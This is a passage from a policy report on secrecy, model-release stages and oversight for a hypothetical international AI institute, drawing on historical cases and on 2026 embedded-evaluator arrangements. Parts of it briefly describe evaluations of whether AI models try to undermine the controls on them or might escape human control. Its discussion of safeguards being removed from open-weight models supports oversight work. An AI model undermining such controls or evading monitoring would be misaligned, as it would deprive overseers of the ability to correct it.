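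They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The newer post-quantum standards do not share them because they use different mathematics, which should also resist future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

Accounts differ on what the government asked for. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The NSA disputed such reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Unlike the study group's proposal, this arrangement has no published procedure, so outsiders cannot tell who may appeal or when a restriction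 ends.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she argues that people trust a code because it has survived determined attempts to break it. If legitimate researchers stopped trying, they would learn less about which codes are weak, while adversaries would keep trying. She also doubts that anyone can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but her argument doesn't depend on whose products people buy.

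The better-supported policy is to keep looking for weaknesses, guard the methods and speed up repairs. Pausing the search would leave fewer findings to leak, and could help for a few months if the companies were well ahead of everyone else and users were replacing the weak systems in the meantime. But two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too.

Anthropic withheld some findings but on 30 November published others about lattice cryptography, one of the foundations of the post-quantum standards. Goldwasser explains that the new attack would need quantum computers of astronomical size to threaten systems in use. Publishing it therefore gave attackers little they could use soon, and gave designers time to choose safer settings. An institute could similarly ask whether attackers could use its own findings before defenders had time to respond.

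### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, found genetic changes that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The results could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but might also help someone make one.

In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. This would have required officials to give the full versions to scientists who needed them, but no system for doing so existed, and export and freedom-of-information laws made one hard to build. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board considered revised papers and reversed its advice,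 unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

Fouchier also needed a Dutch export licence before he could send his manuscript to *Science*. Both papers appeared in full by June 2012. The delay gave people time to debate the risks, but most of that debate came after the teams had finished the experiments and many colleagues had heard the results. Before a sensitive project begins, an AI institute should decide who will review the paper and who could receive a restricted version. An international institute's founding treaty also has to settle whether a member's export office can stop a paper that the institute has approved.

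### Releasing models in stages

Petropoulos and colleagues propose three ways for a European institute to distribute its models. It would release the weights of most models openly. Qualified companies could license the weights of models too dangerous for open release, in exchange for helping to fund the research. For models with extreme risks, the institute would keep the weights and run the models for its users.

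| Release | Who holds the weights | What the institute can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone | Stop distributing the model, but not recall copies |
| Licensed weights | Approved companies or researchers | End a licence and demand deletion, but not reach stolen copies |
| Hosted use | The institute | Ban a user, change the safeguards or withdraw the model |

*Beyond the Binary* would also keep open release for most models. For those that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, it suggests letting only verified researchers download the weights, as some medical databases do with their records. Other people could experiment with these models in sandboxes without receiving the weights.

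Licensed weights are the weakest part of both plans. A licence binds the company that signs it, but it does not physically stop someone who copies the file from using it. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta, whose models were allegedly put to Chinese military use although the licence forbade this. Meta had published those weights for anyone to download, so a small group of vetted licensees should be safer. But if 30 licensees each had a 1% chance a year of losing the weights, the chance of at least one loss would be 26% in the first year and 60% over three years. Every licensee would also need security as strong as the institute's, which few universities or start-ups could afford.

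Hosted use seems better for a model that is still dangerous to release. Licensing makes sense when a leak would be tolerable, for instance when the institute mainly wants companies to help fund the research.

Before releasing a model's weights, the institute should test what a hostile user could turn it into. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 to run more safety tests, and trained a version to perform malicious tasks. It released the model after concluding that the risk was not substantially greater than with models already available. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls the approach sensible but objects that OpenAI judged itself against a standard that keeps changing, without outside oversight. Hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed appeared after the release.

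Small increases in danger add up when each model is compared only with those already released. If each new open-weight model is 5% more dangerous than the last, no single release looks important, but the fifteenth is about twice as dangerous as the starting point. This is another reason for fixed standards of ability. A model above the limit for the most dangerous abilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, should stay protected whatever others have released.

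Petropoulos and colleagues order their release stages by danger, so a more capable model gets a more restrictive release. An institute can also move a single model through these stages in reverse, from hosted use to open weights, as others develop equally capable models. In their plan, research programmes last five to seven years and share their results mainly at the end. That may suit new hardware, but a general model would be obsolete long before then.

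### How long protection lasts

Lifting a restriction once the information is available elsewhere is an old idea. A 1969 American export law first recommended that officials consider whether foreigners could already get a product from another source. In 1979 a court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The injunction ended after a newspaper printed similar information, because there was no longer a secret to protect.

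An institute can estimate when open-weight models will match a model it has kept private by looking at how far they lag behind the leading private models. By Raschka's measure of 3 December, the lag in general ability is about three months. AISI and Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability at between four and seven months. If the institute's model is already behind the private leaders, open-weight models will match it sooner.

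| The institute's model when training ends | Until open models match its general ability | Until they match its hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the best private models | 3 months | 4–7 months |
| Two months behind | 1 month | 2–5 months |
| Four months behind | None | 0–3 months |

If the safety tests take two months, open-weight models will probably have matched a model in the second row on general ability before the results are ready. Protecting a model's hacking ability for a few months can still be valuable, because defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good.

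These figures should set the date of a review, not of an automatic release. The gap could grow if governments or companies stop releasing strong open-weight models, and an average is a poor guide to one rare ability. When the date comes, staff should run the same dangerous-capability tests on the institute's model and the best open-weight models. Every model should get the same tools, number of attempts and extra training, or the open ones may look weaker than they are.

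Even then, the result may be unclear. Suppose the institute's model solves 120 of 200 hacking tasks and the open model solves 110. The difference is five percentage points, but treating the scores as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +15 points. The testers can learn more by comparing which tasks each model solved. If only the institute's model can complete the ten hardest attacks, releasing it would probably add more danger than the difference in overall scores suggests.

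Other assets need protection for different lengths of time. The details of a software flaw should stay secret until most users have installed the fix. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one and then waits another 30 days before publishing the details. A weakness in cryptography may stay dangerous much longer, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. Health records may need to stay confidential for 25 years, so replacing the encryption in 2027 does not protect copies someone took in 2026.

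Every protected item should have its own expiry date, and anyone who wants to extend the restriction should have to give a new reason. Without expiry dates, an institute that restricts ten items a year will have 100 restricted items after a decade. If restrictions last a year on average, it will have about ten at any time, few enough for the reviewers to know them all.

### Whether insights give away more than weights

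An institute that guards its model's weights closely but publishes the training methods that produced them may give away something more valuable than the weights, depending on who uses the methods. Anyone with the hardware to run the weights, such as a criminal group, could use them immediately. The same group could use a training method only if it could also pay for training, but a state or large company could apply the method to every model it trains afterwards.

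If training methods become three times more efficient each year, an insight that makes training 5% more efficient is worth about 16 days of progress, and one that makes it 50% more efficient is worth more than four months. By this measure, a competitor with plenty of computing power would gain more from the larger insight than from stealing a model that open-weight models will match in three months. Ten of the smaller insights together would be worth slightly more than the larger one.

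This calculation exaggerates the loss from publishing. The competitor might have found the same method soon anyway, and may need months to make it work with its own systems. Publication also helps universities, start-ups and safety researchers, whereas theft benefits only the thief. A public institute can therefore reasonably publish small improvements routinely and review the rare large ones. It can delay publishing a large one until others appear to have found it or a fixed period of about six months has passed, whichever comes first. An indefinite restriction would be difficult to justify, since the institute usually cannot tell what other laboratories already know.

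### Releases at the invented institute

At the invented institute, software handles the simplest outputs and the two reviewers check the rest. Staff in the protected tier must submit papers for review ten working days before sending them to a journal, so that the reviewers see any dangerous result before the journal's referees do. If staff submit 100 such papers a year and the institute raises concerns as often as the NSA did, it will question about four. It can hold a paper for up to 60 days while the authors and reviewers look for a solution, such as removing a working attack program. After that, the paper goes out unless the panel that assigns projects to tiers has restricted a specific finding and set an expiry date for the restriction. Authors can appeal through the panel's existing procedure.

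The trillion-parameter model is about as capable as the best private models were two months earlier. The institute hosts it for universities and start-ups in the twelve member countries as soon as the safety tests are done, but does not license the weights. By then, open-weight models have caught up in general ability but not in hacking, so the panel keeps the weights protected and schedules another review in two months. At that review, the best open-weight model completes the same difficult attacks as the institute's model, and neither exceeds the institute's fixed limit for biological weapons. The institute releases the weights with a digital fingerprint so that users can check their copies.

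The cyber-defence programme publishes each flaw 30 days after a fix becomes available, but can ask for more time if many hospitals or power companies haven't installed the fix. It keeps its test set protected as long as the tasks distinguish strong models from weak ones. Each year it retires and publishes the tasks that most open-weight models can solve, leaving out any solution that would still work against software in use.

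## Overseeing work that the public cannot see

The hypothetical institute publishes the number of projects it restricts each year, but outsiders cannot see what happens inside them. A protected tier can conceal a wasted training run, a skipped safety test or a slow change of purpose, such as a cyber-defence team that starts writing attack tools for a member government. In April 1947 an official at the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear laboratories, told staff to classify any documents about experiments on humans that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. A presidential committee discussed the instruction in its 1995 report on the experiments.

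### Why officials keep too many secrets

Officials who handle government secrets share an institute director's incentive to withhold too much. The US executive order on classification lets agencies punish staff for classifying too much as well as too little, but penalties for over-classification are very rare. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission concluded that security rules encouraged over-classification, because staff risked punishment for sharing information and got few rewards for it.

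Most estimates of how much officials over-classify are guesses. A senior Pentagon security official told Congress in 2004 that half of all classified information might be over-classified. Thomas Kean, the 9/11 Commission's chairman, said three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret.

The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the American classification system, produced a better figure in 2006. Agencies had removed more than 25,000 records from the open shelves of the National Archives. Auditors examined 1,353 of them and found that 24% clearly did not qualify for classification and another 12% were doubtful. These records had already been public, so the error rate for new documents may differ. But the audit shows that outsiders with the right clearances can measure over-classification by rechecking a sample.

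### The blueprint's three boards

Petropoulos and colleagues divide oversight among three boards in their blueprint for a European institute. The Member Representative Board, made up of political representatives of the member countries, appoints the executive director, sets the terms of membership and approves major decisions on scaling up or releasing models. It receives quarterly reports but stays out of daily management, because political interference has hampered other public bodies.

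Votes on this board could depend partly on how much each country pays, and major decisions could require a supermajority of the weighted votes. Suppose three of twelve countries each pay 20% of the budget and the other nine share the rest equally. If votes were proportional to payments and a major decision needed two-thirds of them, any two of the large payers could block it. If only half of the votes were allocated by payment and the other half were divided equally among the countries, two large payers would need the support of a third country to block a decision.

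The Mission Alignment Board audits whether the institute is still pursuing its original purpose and publishes parts of its findings, without interference from management. Its members propose their own successors, whom the governments must approve. This makes it harder for a government to fill the board with its supporters, but it may also lead the board to exclude its critics.

The Scaling and Deployment Board would consist of independent experts who advise on releases and audit compliance with the institute's safety and security rules. The board would also help write those rules and, together with the director of security, be responsible for compliance, so it would partly be auditing itself. An institute should assign the audit to people who don't help write the rules and aren't responsible for compliance.

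In the blueprint, the institute's leadership assigns each programme to a tier, so the Mission Alignment Board's audits should cover those decisions. Petropoulos and colleagues try to discourage needless restrictions by making secrecy the exception and suggesting that a programme could be ended for hiding information without a clear security reason. However, a director might never impose such a severe penalty. A poor annual review for the manager responsible would be easier to use.

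The Member Representative Board would have no formal outside oversight. If the governments agreed to turn a defensive programme into an intelligence project, the other two boards could object but not stop them. Sending the Mission Alignment Board's findings to the national parliaments would at least make such a change harder to hide.

### Reviewers who can read secrets

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee is an example of outside review with a public summary. Its nine members come from both houses of Parliament. They read secret material about the intelligence agencies and publish reports in which asterisks mark deletions, which the prime minister can require. The committee sent the prime minister its report on Russia in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election and a long wait for a new committee. A deadline for clearing reports would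 prevent most such delays.

In 2026 two AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six METR employees received company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions.

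METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

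Readers can check little of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

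An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker formal protection because its terms let Anthropic veto the whole review, but the company redacted nothing. That review was based on a single internal report, whereas the later team saw internal data and spoke to staff. Reviewers with deeper access learn more that the company wants to keep secret, so the rules on redaction matter more as access improves.

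Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that others cannot examine. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so they need to see one another's evidence. METR's report supports her concern because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot choose between them.

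### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named four organisations for a first round. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is reviewing the company's internal alignment tests. Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

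The fourth organisation, Apollo Research, is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. The team must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees whom the company has not approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a critic said that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

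Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access.

| Outside team | What the company can keep out of the report | What the team can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Its main conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
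| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, and employees' statements that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently | Unfavourable findings, and how the limits affected them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected its conclusions |

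The ban on reporting results from internal models leaves the most serious gap, since the public has no other way to learn about those models. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. A public institute could copy this arrangement by sending the full version of every audit to the people who oversee its director.

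*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Waiting is sensible when an attacker could exploit the problem, provided the delay has a fixed end. It makes less sense when assessors find that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that finding would not help an attacker.

In early December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Outside researchers told EconoTimes that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Whoever is right, the two sides evidently did not agree clearly enough on the scope before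 the work began.

### What a public body could demand

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also points to social ties between METR's staff and AI companies, and argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to decline the audit.

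The objection about authority is strong, but governments can meet it when they found a public institute by writing the auditors' rights into the treaty. These can include the right to enter any room, read any log and interview any employee in private. The director then could not narrow an inconvenient audit. A contract with a company gives evaluators weaker protection, though their reports can still be informative, as METR's was.

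A public institute also has less to redact than Anthropic, which wanted to avoid helping competitors. An institute that intends to publish most of its training methods has little commercial reason for secrecy. It would still have to redact descriptions of unfixed software flaws, hazardous instructions and details that would help someone steal the weights. Most evidence about cost, safety testing and management could be public.

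The auditors' independence is hard to guarantee, because the governments that fund the institute would also fund them, and people who share a building for years tend to become friends. Fixing the auditors' budget several years ahead, limiting their terms, and barring them from taking a job at the institute soon afterwards would reduce both problems but not remove them.

### Protecting people who report problems

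Employees often know about a problem before an auditor thinks to look for it, so Petropoulos and colleagues include whistleblower protections in their blueprint. In a protected tier, these must cover anyone who reveals secret material to the right recipient, and that recipient must be able to read it.

A 1998 American law created such a channel for intelligence staff. An employee takes an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to Congress's intelligence committees. In 2019, the acting director of national intelligence missed that deadline for a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, and the inspector general had to tell the committees that the complaint existed. An institute's channel should therefore not run through its director.

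Employers can also retaliate through security decisions. A 2012 directive from President Obama forbids agencies to punish whistleblowers by withdrawing their clearances. At an AI institute, a researcher who loses access to the protected tier may lose years of work even if they keep their salary.

European law leaves a gap in whistleblower protection. A 2019 EU directive requires most organisations with at least 50 workers to set up reporting channels, but it does not change the rules on classified information. An organisation founded by treaty may also be immune from national courts. CERN's staff, for example, take employment disputes to a tribunal of the International Labour Organization. An institute founded by treaty therefore has to write its own whistleblower protection and name an outside tribunal to enforce it.

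### Checking decisions about tiers

An audit of tier decisions should look for work placed too high as well as too low. The invented institute's panel hears only 18 cases a year, so auditors can read them all. They should decide each case themselves before seeing the panel's decision, since people who know the official answer tend to agree with it.

The other 102 projects that start each year go straight into the open tier. Suppose five of them belong in the protected tier. If the auditors pick 30 at random, they have an 83% chance of picking at least one of the five. Auditors should also ask how many protected items have passed their expiry dates, a question that takes only a few minutes to answer if the records are in order.

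### What Galileo did about member governments

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has an open service that anyone can use for free. It also has the Public Regulated Service, an encrypted signal that is harder to jam or fake. Only government-authorised users, such as police forces and armies, can receive it.

A 2011 EU decision requires each country that uses the restricted service to appoint an authority to control its users and receivers according to common minimum standards. A country outside the EU needs two agreements, one to protect classified information at least as well as a member state does and one to accept the conditions for using the service.

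Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo, and its companies had built important parts of the satellites. Leaving the EU made it subject to rules on outsiders that it had helped adopt. In January 2018 the EU decided to move a backup security centre from England to Spain. British phones still use Galileo's open service, and Britain could also have negotiated access to the restricted signal, but it would have lost its role in developing the secure parts of the system. The British government was unwilling to rely on a military signal whose security it could not check, so at the end of 2018 it gave up trying to stay involved. It then studied building its own system, estimated to cost £3–5 billion, but abandoned the idea in 2020.

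An AI institute should expect the same distinction between using a protected system and helping to build it. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that full members would vote and have access to upper-tier models, while partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. Before any government receives protected material, it should have an authority responsible for the material, a list of named users, storage as secure as the institute's, and an agreement to accept inspections.

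The comparison with Galileo does not hold for copies of a model's weights. Galileo's operators can change the encryption keys so that a country that has left the programme can no longer read the signal, but a government that has received a model's weights keeps them. The institute should therefore let member governments use protected models on its own machines without giving any of them a copy of the weights.

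Software flaws create a different conflict of interest, because a government's cybersecurity agency wants to repair them while its intelligence service may want to exploit them. If twelve governments learn the details of a flaw before users have a fix, any one of them could use it against the others. The institute should tell governments how to protect their systems but withhold the details needed for an attack.

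### How legal form affects security

The legal analysis that Petropoulos and colleagues commissioned favours a joint undertaking, a body that the EU sets up with member countries and often with private partners. Because it is an EU body, the EU's rules on classified information, financial audits and public access to documents largely apply to it. Members outside the EU would probably need security agreements like those for Galileo before they could see classified work.

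A group of at least three EU countries can instead ask the European Commission to establish a European digital infrastructure consortium. The consortium follows its own statutes and, on matters EU law does not cover, the law of the country where it has its seat. Its founders therefore have more freedom over security, but they have to write more of the rules themselves or rely on the host country's. Other EU countries may later join on "fair and reasonable terms". The statutes should specify that joining does not by itself give access to the protected tier. Otherwise, the founders might have to give that access to a government with poor security.

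### Who oversees the invented institute

The invented institute is a treaty organisation like CERN, so its twelve member governments have to write their own rules for security and oversight. A council with one representative from each country appoints the director, sets the strategy and receives a quarterly report, but it cannot assign projects to tiers.

The council chooses the five members of a separate audit board from candidates proposed by national science academies, and each member serves one six-year term. The board employs four full-time auditors, who together work more than six times as many weeks each year as METR spent on its study at Anthropic. The auditors go through the same vetting as other staff in the protected tier and can read that tier's records, but they have no direct access to the weights.

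When the auditors finish a report, the head of security has 15 working days to propose deletions, but may do so only where publication would help someone steal an asset or carry out an attack. Two retired judges settle any disagreement. The report is published after 30 working days even if the judges are still deciding, in which case the disputed passages are blacked out. Every deletion is marked, and vetted council members can read the full text.

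Staff can report a concern directly to the audit board. If the institute suspends a whistleblower's access for security reasons, the board must confirm the suspension within ten working days or it lapses. The treaty also lets the whistleblower appeal to an international employment tribunal.

A member government that leaves can no longer use protected models from the day its membership ends. Its citizens can keep their jobs, subject to a new review of any ties that its departure has made riskier. The host country must give three years' notice before leaving, and the remaining members have a treaty right to remove or erase every drive that holds protected material before the host takes back the site.

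## What tiered controls have cost and prevented

Audits can show whether an institute follows its rules, but not whether the benefits of those rules outweigh their drawbacks. Nobody has measured this for an AI institute with tiered controls, because none has run for long enough. The best evidence on the drawbacks comes from other kinds of restriction: security rules for pathogens, secrecy orders on wartime inventions, legal terms on the use of genes and laboratory mice, and the distance economists must travel to use confidential records. Evidence on how well restrictions protect against harm is much scarcer and consists mostly of cases where they failed.

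### Security rules for dangerous pathogens

Two US laws, passed in 2001 and 2002, tightened control over anthrax, Ebola and other listed pathogens, and introduced the vetting that laboratories still use. In 2010, Dias and colleagues counted how many research papers each million dollars of US funding produced before and after 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover, for comparison. Morse (2015) reviews their figures in *Pathogen Security*.

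| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that the research had become two to five times as expensive. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, and the rules cannot have caused that increase. Adjusted for it, the cost per paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

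Even the smaller figures may overstate the effect of the rules. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) notes that the team could not match funding to particular papers. Morse adds that the study did not account for the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal experiments in high-containment buildings. He also says universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants, though that presumably affected *Klebsiella* researchers too. Morse works at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and helped design the original rules, so he has some stake in defending them, but these objections are reasonable.

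Funding for the field rose after 2001, scientists published more papers each year, and more institutions took part. New researchers also joined, although many soon left. An institute that looked only at its total output could therefore miss a large fall in output per dollar.

Scientists complained mostly about time and paperwork. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of researchers working with these pathogens said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% had used research money for security upgrades. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of respondents agreed that the government should regulate the pathogens.

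### Secrecy orders on wartime inventions

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, including work on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Inventors could not disclose their inventions, receive patents on them or appeal the orders. The office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, so secrecy might have lasted five years for an invention from 1940 but only a few months for one from 1945.

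Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate the effect of longer secrecy. He compared secret patents with others from the same technical class and year, and checked the results against about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The patents considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy itself caused the difference.

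Gross found that secrecy had no effect on the citations of government contractors. These contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, so other people could still build on it. If the same applies to AI, withholding a finding will do less damage when many researchers inside the protected tier can use it.

Most of the lost follow-on work seems to have been in the first few years. Patents kept secret for less time gained more citations from inventions filed three or four years later, but this advantage then faded. The effect on firms lasted longer, until at least 1960. Firms that had received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and small firms and those without government contracts accounted for most of this effect. Gross cannot be certain whether these firms invented less or only applied for fewer patents.

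Secrecy also delayed products. Gross searched the chemical company Du Pont's catalogues for new chemical terms from patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents did in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups.

Gross could not count follow-on work from before February 1947, when patents began listing citations. Officials also chose unusually important inventions for secrecy, and these would have attracted more citations anyway. Comparing inventions kept secret for longer and shorter periods reduces this problem if officials did not become more selective during the war, and Gross found little sign that they did. The study found an effect on whether a patent received one or two citations, but not on whether it received many, so longer secrecy may have prevented many modest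 improvements but few major ones.

Lifting a secrecy order took longer than imposing one. Any one of four agencies could have an invention kept secret, but all four had to agree to lift the order, which took two to six months. One agency's records list 4,837 orders, with only 311 marked as lifted. An AI institute with several reviewers could easily make the same mistake by letting any one of them restrict a finding but requiring all of them to approve its release.

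### Legal terms on genes and mice

The private company Celera published a draft of the human genome in 2001. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. Companies that wanted to develop products had to negotiate a licence. The publicly funded Human Genome Project had resequenced the same genes by 2003, after which Celera's terms no longer applied to them.

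Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied 1,682 genes that Celera had held for up to two years. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. But the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically promising genes first, so Celera's genes may have been less interesting.

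Williams addressed this with two further tests. The first followed each gene over time and found that research on it increased once Celera's terms ended. The second compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Nothing known about the genes beforehand predicted their year of release, yet knowledge of the 2003 group lagged for years. She estimates the overall loss of research and products at 20–30%.

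That is a large effect for a restriction that lasted two years at most and did not hide the data. Celera may still have done more good than harm, because its competition may have made the public project finish sooner. It is also risky to generalise from this case. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared successful and unsuccessful applications for gene patents and found no important average effect on later research. The terms of a particular contract may therefore matter more than whether somebody owns the material.

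A study of access to engineered laboratory mice found that removing restrictions can bring new people into a field. DuPont controlled the patents on two methods of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Scientists who wanted these mice had to buy costly licences and report their progress to the company every year. In 1998 and 1999, DuPont made agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee (American Economic Association, *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?*, 2016).

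In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) compared research on Cre-lox and Onco mice with research on mice engineered by other methods, which the agreements did not cover. They linked 2,171 kinds of mice to the papers that first described them and tracked citations to those papers. After the agreements, research on Cre-lox and Onco mice attracted more new researchers and covered a wider range of topics, and scientists did not create fewer new mice. Williams reports that an early version of the study estimated that citations rose by 20–40%.

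Only about a tenth of the mice in the sample were Cre-lox or Onco mice, according to a preliminary version of the paper by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009). The agreements also made these mice available from a large public repository, so the results combine the effects of better legal terms and easier supply.

### The distance to a secure room

The US Census Bureau holds confidential records on people and companies. Until recently, researchers could analyse them only at its headquarters or in a secure data centre, and the researchers, their projects and their results all had to pass checks. Between 1994 and 2019 the bureau and its partners built a network of 31 such centres, mostly at universities.

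*How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) followed 10,060 empirical economists and compared those with a centre at their own institution with those without one. A local centre increased use of the confidential data by 116–118% of the average and publications in leading journals by about 18%. The security rules were the same everywhere, so the difference comes from having a centre nearby.

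Universities had to apply for a centre, and the successful ones may have been improving anyway. Nagaraj and Tranchero found no sign of this in earlier trends, and they got similar results when they compared empirical economists with theorists at the same universities, who had little use for the data. Only part of the 18% came from people who used the data. Some of their colleagues changed topics or methods after hearing about the results, so the figure does not measure the value of access to an individual researcher.

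The network costs more than $7 million a year, or over $200,000 per centre, excluding construction and rent. Nagaraj and Tranchero think the benefits would justify building more centres. In a later summary, *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) find that most users are established researchers at prestigious institutions. Even when a secure room is open to every qualified applicant, it can mostly serve people who have the time and money to get there.

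### Which costs carry over to AI

Only Gross measured secrecy, and he did so in a wartime economy. The other studies concern material that people could read about or publish on but could not freely handle, sell or access.

| Evidence | What it measures | Closest case at an AI institute | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dias and colleagues | Security rules for handling material | Vetting, records and secure buildings for model weights | Fairly well, though AI research has no animal experiments to pay for |
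| Gross | Secrecy | Withheld findings and training methods | Well for the direction of the effect, poorly for its size |
| Williams | Property rights | Licence terms on a model that companies want to use | Only where the institute charges or restricts commercial users |
| Murray and colleagues | Property rights and ease of supply | Simpler terms for outside researchers | Fairly well, because newcomers face similar obstacles |
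| Nagaraj and Tranchero | Distance | Protected models that people can study only on site | Well for on-site work, poorly for remote access |

These losses cannot be added together, because the studies measure different things, such as papers, citations and products, and a researcher who gives up because of the vetting does not also give up because of the journey. AI research also moves faster than most of these fields, so if a two-year restriction on genes had lasting effects, a restriction of a few months on a training method might too, but none of this evidence covers so short a period.

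### Why thefts that did not happen are hard to count

It is hard to count the thefts that security controls have prevented, because a thief who gives up on a well-guarded laboratory leaves no record. Successful thefts are also hard to count, since they may go unnoticed or the victim may not disclose them. In early 2023, for example, a hacker got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI and took details about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board, but the public learned of it only from press reports in July 2024.

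Thefts are also too rare for a reliable comparison. Suppose ordinary security leaves an institute with a 4% chance of theft each year and strict security halves it. Researchers would have to watch about 50 institutes of each kind for 23 years to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test.

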